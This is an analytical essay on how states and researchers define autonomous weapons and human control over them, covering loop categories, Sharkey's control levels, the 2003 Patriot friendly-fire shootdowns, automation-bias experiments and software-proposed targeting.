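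| Understanding intent | Britain | The machine's abilities |
| Learning | China, France | The machine's abilities |
| Indiscriminate killing | China | The weapon's effects |
| No way to stop it, or no link to commanders | China, France, Netherlands | What people can do about the machine |
| Capabilities "exceeding human expectations" | China | What an observer can anticipate |
| Unpredictable actions | Britain, France | What an observer can anticipate |

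Jamming can disable a weapon's off switch without changing how the weapon chooses its targets, so the switch is neither a task nor an ability in the ordinary sense.

The engineers who trained a weapon's software may foresee a change that surprises its operator, so China's phrase "human expectations" needs to specify which humans. China seems to have noticed that the list was imprecise, since it encouraged more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution.

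Britain, China and France all connect unpredictability with some advanced ability. France infers it from learning, China includes it in the meaning of learning, and Britain says only that individual actions "may not" be predictable. None of them treats unpredictability as enough by itself to make a weapon autonomous. Whether it belongs in the concept at all is a separate dispute.

These features differ in how easily an inspector could check them. Inspectors can test whether a weapon attacks without a command, and they can compare its software before and after a mission to see whether its rules have changed. There is no agreed test for whether a weapon understands intent.

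### Who benefits from a high threshold

Critics charge that states set the threshold for autonomy just high enough to exclude the weapons they plan to build. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, attributes the differences between definitions partly to states' technology, strategic interests and ethics. Taddeo and Blanchard warned that Britain's threshold would permit "ever-increasing use" of autonomous weapons as long as none of them understood intent. Mako makes a similar charge against China and adds that the country is developing many of the capabilities that fall outside its ban.

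The pattern fits the charge well, although motives are hard to prove. Britain and France said outright that the weapons they were defining did not exist. Whatever China intended, a ban that applies only to weapons with five characteristics at once is easy to avoid, because a manufacturer can remove one.

A wide definition of autonomous weapons bans nothing if a separate rule settles which weapons are prohibited. This answers the objection, made by defenders of high thresholds, that a low threshold would ban useful defences such as Phalanx. China itself implicitly accepts the point by dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

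The other reply is that a low threshold misses what is new. If a gun from 1980 and a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules both count simply as autonomous, the definition omits a difference that should matter to lawyers and commanders. Taddeo and Blanchard agree with this criticism even though they reject high thresholds. It is the better of the two replies, but a rule can account for learning without making it a requirement for autonomy. The rule could cover all weapons that select and engage targets and add stricter duties for those that learn in use, such as a new legal review whenever their targeting rules change.

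There is still a case for a narrow ban on weapons that nobody has built. States may find it easier to give up something that no army relies on, and the ban could stop a dangerous weapon from becoming normal. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that this approach may help regulation get ahead of technology, but worry that it could hamper innovation.

Such a ban can work only if each of its conditions identifies a danger. "Impossible to stop" and "learns beyond human expectations" both do, but joining them with "and" exempts any weapon with an off switch, even one that learns to attack new kinds of target. Joining them with "or" would cover that weapon, but might also ban Harpy without an abort mode, and perhaps the anti-vehicle mine. The Dutch definition suggests that the lack of an off switch can be a moderate threshold by itself. It would cover that version of Harpy and exclude Phalanx, without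 requiring a weapon to learn.

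## Human in, on and out of the loop

The most familiar way of sorting weapons ignores what the machine understands or learns, and asks only what a person can do about an attack. It places a human in, on or out of a "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on killer robots, defines three categories of robotic weapon:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can choose targets and use force "only with a human command".
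- A human-on-the-loop weapon can do so by itself, but an operator oversees it and "can override the robots' actions".
- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do so "without any human input or interaction".

The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" make sense only if the loop is one cycle of choosing a target and attacking it. A human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only after a human has approved that attack. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while a human watches and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop if nobody supervises the weapon or nobody could stop it in time. Buying the weapon, switching it on and sending it to an area come before the cycle starts. If they counted as human input, humans would never be out of the loop.

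The prepositions describe different powers, although they suggest a scale from more control to less. A human in the loop can authorise an attack, and a human on the loop can stop one. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile can only authorise an attack, because they choose the target and cannot recall the missile after launch. Scharre and Horowitz note that some cruise missiles fly for several hours, during which the people who launched them may not know what is happening at the target. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link that lets its crew change the target in flight. Both kinds of missile have a human in the loop, but only the Tomahawk's crew can correct a mistake after launch. The crew of the Phalanx gun can stop an attack they never authorised, which for some purposes may be more useful than the power to authorise one.

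### The American terms

A later Human Rights Watch briefing, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), matches the group's categories to the Pentagon's. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to human-supervised autonomous (now "operator-supervised"), and "out of the loop" to autonomous.

Human Rights Watch pointed out that the Pentagon's use of the term "autonomous" also includes supervised weapons such as Phalanx. Readers who take the term to mean "unsupervised" will misread American policy.

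The match between "in the loop" and "semi-autonomous" depends on a loose paraphrase of the Pentagon's definition. Human Rights Watch describes a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages "specific targets or types of targets" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's definition covers individual targets and specific groups of targets, but not types of targets. Under Human Rights Watch's wording, a crew that sent Harpy to hunt for one type of radar would be using a semi-autonomous weapon.

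"On the loop" is less demanding than the Pentagon's term "operator-supervised". The Pentagon requires that operators be able to step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", while Scharre and Horowitz require only that they be able to halt the weapon. They concede that in fast engagements the crew may be able to halt it only after it has fired a wrong shot. Such a weapon would meet the Pentagon's test only if that one shot did not cause unacceptable damage.

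An operator who can only watch a weapon is neither in the loop nor on it. The maker of MANTIS, a German gun system that protects military bases, describes engagement processes "which the operator only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If the operator could not override the system, they were out of the loop.

The loop terminology also caused confusion about what American policy required. Human Rights Watch credited the 2012 directive with recognising that a human must be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. This had some basis, because by default the directive limited unsupervised autonomous weapons to non-lethal force, although senior officials could waive this limit. But its general requirement was for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could arguably exercise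 when ordering a launch. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, explained that this wording reflected "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

### "Fully autonomous"

Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons with humans out of the loop and for weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that that person is effectively out of it. One example was a planned American swarm, in which a single operator with a laptop would direct many aircraft. Many experts doubted that one person could oversee dozens or hundreds of them.

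Including weapons with token supervision is sensible, since otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the label by adding a stop button that nobody has time to press. But it is hard to say how much supervision is enough, and Human Rights Watch's treatment of air defences did not make this clearer. It quoted P. W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, who wrote that the operator of one such system has half a second to override it. By the group's own test, that system seems to leave humans effectively out of the loop.

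Yet Human Rights Watch did not count such defences as fully autonomous. Following a distinction made by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, it called them "automatic" because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. To count as fully autonomous, a weapon therefore had to meet a test of human supervision and a separate test of the machine and its surroundings. This helped Human Rights Watch to maintain in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

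Scharre and Horowitz describe a simpler usage, in which a machine is fully autonomous if it performs a function by itself and humans cannot intervene. Harpy is fully autonomous in this sense. When Britain promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, it used a much more demanding definition, which required the weapon to understand intent. France's 2016 definition required the weapon to have no link to the chain of command. A promise about "fully autonomous weapons" is hard to assess unless whoever makes it says which definition they mean.

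### One weapon, several modes

The categories describe how people are using a weapon at a given time, so one machine can fall into several. A Patriot battery has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, although the radar, launchers and missiles are the same.

Phalanx has a land-based version called C-RAM, which the United States first sent to bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication that Human Rights Watch quotes, a human operator certifies the target, which would put a human in the loop. Singer, whose remark about half a second concerned the same system, wrote that its operator "really only exercises veto power", which would put the human on the loop. The two accounts may describe different procedures, and examining the gun would not show whether the human is in or on the loop.

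Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that an earlier version of Brimstone, a British missile, had only an "autonomous" mode, in which it could search for targets inside an area that the operator had marked out. This mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. The missile now has both modes.

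Human Rights Watch's wording obscures this because it defines out-of-the-loop weapons by what they are "capable of". Under a strict reading, a weapon that can fire by itself would be out of the loop even when an operator approves every shot. The South Korean border sentry SGR-A1, for example, needed a human command to fire, according to Human Rights Watch, but an engineering magazine reported that it also had an automatic mode. It is more useful to classify a weapon by the mode in use and to report its other modes separately.

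### The seven weapons

| Weapon | Where the human is | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Out of the loop | The mine may not "select" anything |
| Unguided artillery rocket | In the loop, if the scheme applies | The rocket has no part in choosing a target |
| Remotely piloted drone | In the loop | None |
| Phalanx | On the loop | The crew may have no time to stop it |
| Patriot | In the loop in semi-automatic mode, on the loop in automatic mode | Approval may mean only accepting a recommendation |
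| Harpy | Out of the loop, or on the loop if somebody watches and can abort | Human Rights Watch classed it differently |
| Small attack drone | In the loop while it pursues the marked target | The software may switch to another target |

Human Rights Watch listed Harpy among weapons that "currently retain humans in or on the loop", but the organisation's description of Harpy mentions no human role after launch. Scharre and Horowitz classify it as a weapon with humans out of the loop, which is correct under Human Rights Watch's own definitions.

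The American HARM, an anti-radar missile, is faster than the loitering munition Harpy but has no time to search for a target. Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour and is airborne for about four and a half minutes, so a crew must fire it at a particular radar or waste it. A loitering munition may have no better sensor or software than a homing missile. The human moves from in the loop to out of it largely because the weapon has more time and a larger area to search.

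The mine is a doubtful case for the opposite reason. Scharre and Horowitz agree that nobody is in the loop when it explodes, but note that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out because they are simple and stay where people put them. They make an exception for the encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that opens when a ship passes and releases a torpedo that follows a nearby target. They count it with the loitering munitions, since it pursues its target as Harpy does. For an ordinary mine, it seems best to say that humans are out of the loop and leave open whether the mine selects its target.

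The small attack drone still has a human in the loop after jamming cuts its link, because the pilot has already authorised the attack. If it then hits a lorry the pilot never marked, no human was in the loop for that attack.

### What the human decides

Critics often object that "a human is in the loop" leaves out what the human decides. The operator of a semi-automatic Patriot judges targets that a computer has already labelled. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot in a similar position, who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The operator and the pilot are both in the loop for the decision to attack, but they rely heavily on a computer to identify the target.

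Any claim that a human is in, on or out of the loop should name the decision it refers to. When Scharre and Horowitz sort existing weapons into the three categories, they specify that the human is in, on or out of the loop "for selecting and engaging specific targets". Two official assurances quoted by Human Rights Watch show why this matters. The Pentagon stated that "the choice of which individual targets to engage with lethal force" would stay under human control for the foreseeable future. Britain stated in 2011 that it had no intention of developing systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". Harpy would break the American assurance but might not break the British one, because an officer who orders the launch intervenes in the chain of command.

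Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, argue that the degree of human control, even when properly specified, is not enough to define autonomy, because it does not distinguish a machine that follows pre-programmed instructions from one that can operate in changing surroundings. They therefore add the environment as another dimension. They call an unsupervised machine "automatic" in a predictable environment and "autonomous" in an unpredictable one.

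This is a fair criticism of the loop as a definition of autonomy, but the added dimension makes the label harder to apply. An unsupervised Harpy might count as automatic over an empty desert and autonomous over a city, so its label could presumably change in mid-flight. An investigator can at least check the loop categories by asking who could do what.

Alwardt and Krüger also rated some weapons for human control, from 1 (total) to 4 (none). They gave a cruise missile a 1, the remotely piloted Reaper drone a 2, Phalanx a 3 and an anti-personnel mine a 4. They rated the missile as under more human control than the drone because their top grade includes actions that people have "hard-coded" in advance. The ratings are only rough examples, but they raise the question of whether planning an attack counts as controlling it.

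### The Dutch "wider loop"

As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Dutch government's approach, commanders exercise human control at the planning stage of the targeting process. The loop then includes choosing the target type, area and time, and deciding to launch. By this standard, almost every weapon has a human in the loop. Harpy's crew are in it, and so are the soldiers who plan a minefield.

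This view has some merit. An artillery crew exercise all their control before firing, yet people don't generally say that unguided rockets are out of human control. If planning is enough control for the rocket, it is not obvious why it should not be enough for Harpy.

Planners settle more with the rocket, which flies to coordinates a person chose, than with Harpy, which attacks any radar in the area that meets its stored criteria. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a related distinction in assessing the Dutch approach. They accept that it has some use in deliberate targeting, where planners know of an objective in advance and can map it, but consider it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up during an operation. They worry most about loitering weapons near civilians, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold when the weapon finds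 a target.

The wider loop is most convincing when planners have picked out one particular target, such as a bridge, but it adds least there because a human has also chosen the target under the narrow loop. The two loops lead to different conclusions mainly for weapons that search for members of a class of targets. Under the Dutch approach, a decision about the class counts as control over the attack on each member. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Geneva group in 2019 that control "in the wider loop" did not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

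Any description of a weapon should still include planning, since two Harpy missions with no human on the loop can differ greatly in how carefully people prepared them. Describing the planning separately would be clearer than broadening the meaning of "the loop" to include everything.

### Roff's objection

*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, as saying that the idea of keeping a human in the loop is "unhelpful" and may be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". She refers to what Britain's defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the aircraft has decided to go to war. "These systems are always going to be used by humans," Roff says. A promise that a human will be in "some loop" is therefore easy to keep, but it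 leaves unanswered the hard questions about what the machine does after launch.

This is a strong argument against the wide loop and against assurances that do not specify which loop they mean. It is weaker against the narrow loop, because the decision to take an aircraft out of its hangar is not part of the cycle of choosing and attacking a target. For example, Harpy's crew decide to use it, but humans are still out of the loop when it selects a radar to attack.

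*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense. By definition, this person is in even the narrow loop, since the weapon cannot fire without them. The categories record who has the power to authorise or stop an attack, but not whether anyone uses it with understanding.

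For her own research, Roff recorded capabilities instead. According to Conn, she compiled a database of 284 weapon systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries and coded each for about 20 capabilities, such as homing and target identification. She grouped these into self-mobility, self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had self-determination. The method avoids vague talk of loops and is good for tracking technical trends. But a Patriot system has the same capabilities whether its crew use the semi-automatic or the automatic mode, so a list of capabilities cannot replace a description of what people do.

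### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has proposed a finer scale. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted its levels from research on human-machine interaction and related them to the psychology of human reasoning. The scale is older than that paper. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), published by a Catalan peace institute, already has all five levels:

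1. A human engages with and selects the target and initiates the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and initiates the attack without human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 all have a human in the loop, so the scale divides that category more finely than the others. A drone pilot who searches the video for a target is at level 1, and a semi-automatic Patriot operator who approves the computer's recommendation is at level 3. Phalanx is at level 4 if its crew have time to veto an attack, and Harpy is at level 5.

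Amoroso and Tamburrini took the scale from Sharkey's earlier chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016), and altered the last two levels. At their level 4, a supervising human can override the program's choices and abort the attack. This describes the crew's powers more fully, but it does not mention a time limit, so a crew with half a second to react gets the same grade as one with half a minute. At their level 5, the program acts on mission goals that people set at planning or activation, "without further human involvement". This addresses Roff's point about the hangar, since the definition allows for people launching the weapon and still places it at the lowest level of human control.

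They use the levels to write rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this level of control is required". The conditions concern what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. States would have to agree internationally on any exception to the default:

- Levels 1 and 2 are the default for all weapons.
- Level 3 may be enough for deliberate targeting, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because a human can still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering.
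- Level 4 may be acceptable only for weapons with exclusively defensive functions, such as Phalanx when it protects a ship from incoming missiles.
- Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits on area and time are so strict that every targeting decision is traceable to a human.

Experts can disagree about a weapon's level. Amoroso and Tamburrini give Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as an example of level 4. But according to Human Rights Watch, the system recommends a response and an operator has to give the command to fire, which is level 3. Patriot's automatic mode is defensive, but it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, so it fits the exception less well than a gun that shoots at shells.

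The boundary between levels 1 and 5 depends on how precisely a human has defined the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a salvo of missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. If the order was to destroy one specific line of tanks, they assign the attack to level 1 because a human chose that group, even though each missile seems to choose its own target, which suggests level 5. They treat Brimstone's search mode as a borderline case and would not allow it as an exception, even though the operator must believe that there are valid targets in the area. The wording that states agreed in Geneva in 2026 similarly refers to a "specific group of targets", which would probably lead to similar arguments about what counts as a group.

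Predictability affects which level the rules require, though it is not part of the scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that anything that may make a weapon less predictable, including loitering, learning and swarming, is a strong reason to require level 1 or 2. Harpy loiters, so an abort button would probably not be enough, and a human would have to choose each radar. Harpy's rule for attacking is simple and fixed, but its crew may be unable to forecast which radars will be transmitting in the area over the next few hours.

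## Whether a supervising human can intervene

The power to approve or stop an attack is worth little if the operator has no time to use it or no grounds for thinking the machine is wrong.

### How many seconds the operator has

Scharre and Horowitz found that militaries use supervised autonomous modes mainly against attacks that come too fast for a human to respond. Relying on a human to stop the weapon in these situations is therefore somewhat questionable, since the human may also be too slow to intervene.

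The figures below are hypothetical. If a radar detects a missile at 20 kilometres, the missile arrives after about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 24 seconds at 850 metres a second. Suppose the defenders must destroy it at least 2 kilometres away, the system needs 8 seconds to detect and classify it, and an interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
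|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the full 20 km | 67 s | 24 s |
| Time until it is 2 km away | 60 s | 21 s |
| Left after 8 s for detection and classification | 52 s | 13 s |
| Left after 2 s for the interceptor's flight | 50 s | 11 s |

The last row applies to a crew that must approve the shot. A crew with only a veto may have less time, because an automatic weapon can fire as soon as it classifies the target. The interceptor would then meet the slower missile about 14 seconds after launch and the faster one after about 7, and the crew could abort only during that flight. If the weapon is a gun, the crew cannot stop the shell once it has been fired.

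Intervening is even harder when several missiles arrive in succession. If one arrives every 5 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each, the operator falls further behind with every missile. The tenth decision comes too late against the slower type, and the second comes too late against the faster type. The crew could approve the whole group at once, but then nobody would have checked whether one of the tracks was a friendly aircraft.

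The two arrangements also have opposite results when the crew runs out of time. If the crew must approve each shot, the weapon does not fire and the incoming missile gets through, whereas if they can only veto, the weapon fires at whatever it has targeted.

Some control does not depend on the few seconds a supervisor has to intervene. A commander can decide when to switch the weapon on, and planners can keep friendly aircraft out of its reach. But in the best-documented failures of supervision, lack of time was only part of the problem.

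### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their screen showed what appeared to be an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, a type that homes in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's screens present the computer's conclusions as icons, so nothing the crew saw resembled an aircraft. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

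A minute is roughly what the slower missile in the calculation allows. But the crew had very little to check in that minute:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they reflected missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado met them.
- The lack of an answer to the query was one of the criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A missile would not have answered either, so silence could not distinguish the two.
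- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

The inquiry thought that this wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had followed their rules of engagement, as US Central Command also found (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

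The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but meant only that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters. It did not specify the firing mode, but its description of a crew who considered the threat and launched suggests that a human was in the loop and approved the shot. Other American accounts suggest that crews mostly used the automatic mode at the time. If a human did approve the launch, that approval added hardly anything to the computer's assessment.

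The inquiry's 12 recommendations included research into transponder failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and cockpit warnings should cover every type of failure. These measures would give a Patriot crew better information, which they needed at least as much as extra time.

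### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to ensure a second look before any further launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the army's later study of Patriot crews.

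On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

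The standby procedure had nominally put a human in the loop, because the weapon could not fire until a person acted. The tactical director did act, but he either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. A person in that position has about as much control over the weapon as someone who fires it by accident.

Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

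These accounts conflict on whether anyone ordered a launch and whether the radars misidentified a real aircraft or showed a target that did not exist. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators were fooled. If Hawley is right about the interference, the second battery's report may have looked like confirmation without being independent evidence.

Hawley says an army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, and he considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

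The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot battery near Najaf was preparing to fire at an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. No soldiers were hurt.

### Why a rare error can be a common one

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot therefore shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500 sorties. The system looks much less safe when its errors are counted per firing. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), American batteries fired on only 11 occasions, and two of these, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

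Both figures describe the same two mistakes. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs something like the second, because the operator has to judge how often such a symbol is wrong. Where real targets are scarce, even a tiny false-alarm rate means that a large share of the alarms are false. It would therefore have been rational for Patriot crews to be much more suspicious of their screens than the system's general record suggested.

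Patriot crews' training encouraged them to trust the system rather than use their own judgement. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attacks. Hawley reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify tracks, but that the crews' training did not cover this. Army investigators criticised the training for rewarding "rote drills" over judgement.

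An army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised crews to operate the Patriot manually rather than on automatic. The Defense Science Board recommended repairs to the identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defences, and more control for operators, supported by new software, displays and training. In a fuller version of its findings, which Hawley quotes, the board called for training with "unbriefed surprises".

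The most immediate change was that the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. No more Patriots were launched in the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley notes that this restriction was possible only because no more Iraqi missiles arrived. There is often too little time to ask for permission before firing at a ballistic missile.

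Hawley had warned the army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, so he has some motive to see the accidents as inevitable. But the two inquiries he did not run reached similar conclusions about training and trust. In 2017 he concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with somebody at the controls.

### Experiments on automation bias

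Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite fault of rejecting a machine's good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and pictures that hid some identifying features. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing", and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

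Participants changed their answers in 23% of cases. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners knowing enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

These percentages count changes after good advice as well as bad, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so some of the switching may have been sensible.

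In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022. In the main comparison, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and civilians in 11.6%. The summary statistics show higher rates, 14% and 23%, but in a similar ratio. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

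Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated than the civilians', and tentatively credit military education. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and someone who can identify an aircraft unaided has less need of advice. This would support training in the task itself more than in the nature of AI. It also suggests that the Patriot crews were so exposed because they saw only a symbol on the screen, not an aircraft they could identify.

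The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when advisers were described as well tested (8.5%) as when they were described as still in testing (4.6%), and hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as a proper response to evidence of reliability, which it usually would be in real life. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so a reassuring label was enough to change the cadets' behaviour. An army supplies the same kind of label when it tells its crews to trust a system.

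Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a night in a control station. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, nobody's life depended on it, and every round required a decision. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the army's study of Patriot crews, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Cadets who resist bad advice in a short survey may still follow it at the end of a long watch.

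A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The supervisor of a more accurate machine is therefore probably less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

### Targets that software proposes

When software proposes targets for deliberate attacks, the pace of checking depends on how many targets commanders want to attack and how many people they assign to check them, rather than on how soon a missile will arrive.

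Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. These figures describe the speed of the whole process, not how long anyone spent approving a target. But if a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, each target can get only a hundredth of the human attention, and the software has to do the rest of the work.

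In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel (also called Habsora) to recommend targets and Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants. According to early press reports, officers had only seconds to decide on a target that Lavender had proposed. Kahn and colleagues consider this "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by Dwoskin. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The claim about seconds is therefore disputed, but they give no alternative approval time.

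Their correction matters less for control than it may seem. A commander who decides in advance how certain an identification must be makes an important choice, but only about the rate of error. In a hypothetical case where the software names 1,000 people with an accurately measured confidence of 95%, about 50 of the names will be wrong. The commander's decision does not determine which 50. To find them, somebody must examine each case using evidence that the software has not used or has misread.

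A longer approval time would not prove much by itself. An officer could spend 20 minutes rereading the same data that misled the software, while another could reject a target in ten seconds because a drone's camera shows a child at the door.

### When supervision works

Supervisors can catch errors, and the evidence against Patriot crews partly supports this. The British inquiry believed that the Tornado would probably have been saved if the crew had waited or had seen the wider air picture. Direct evidence of successful supervision in combat is harder to find, partly because there is no wreckage to investigate when someone rightly calls off an attack.

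Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, but he does not think it is hopeless. He wants crews to accept that the system is fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on difficult cases until they understand how it reaches its conclusions. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people stay wary during complex operations. Since 2003, Patriot trainees have learned to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for.

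Romeo and Conti, whose research Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly advise designers that the best protection is to make people verify a machine's output independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to require that machines explain their recommendations to operators. These explanations would help an operator notice a bad rule, such as Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but would help less with bad data because they would be based on the same data.

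More human involvement can also cause errors. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Hawley also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise too closely. Defenders of automatic modes are right that human approval has drawbacks, and these may well outweigh the benefits when there are many fast missiles and no friendly aircraft nearby.

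The problem persists with modern equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet and nearly hit another aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many failings, some systemic.

### What an "in the loop" label has to mean

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should act as a fail-safe that prevents unlawful attacks. This suggests a practical test of the label, which is whether the operator would refuse a wrong target of a kind the machine can be expected to propose occasionally. An army could measure this by inserting false targets into realistic exercises without warning and counting the refusals. It would also have to count refusals of genuine targets, since an operator who rejects everything would otherwise pass.

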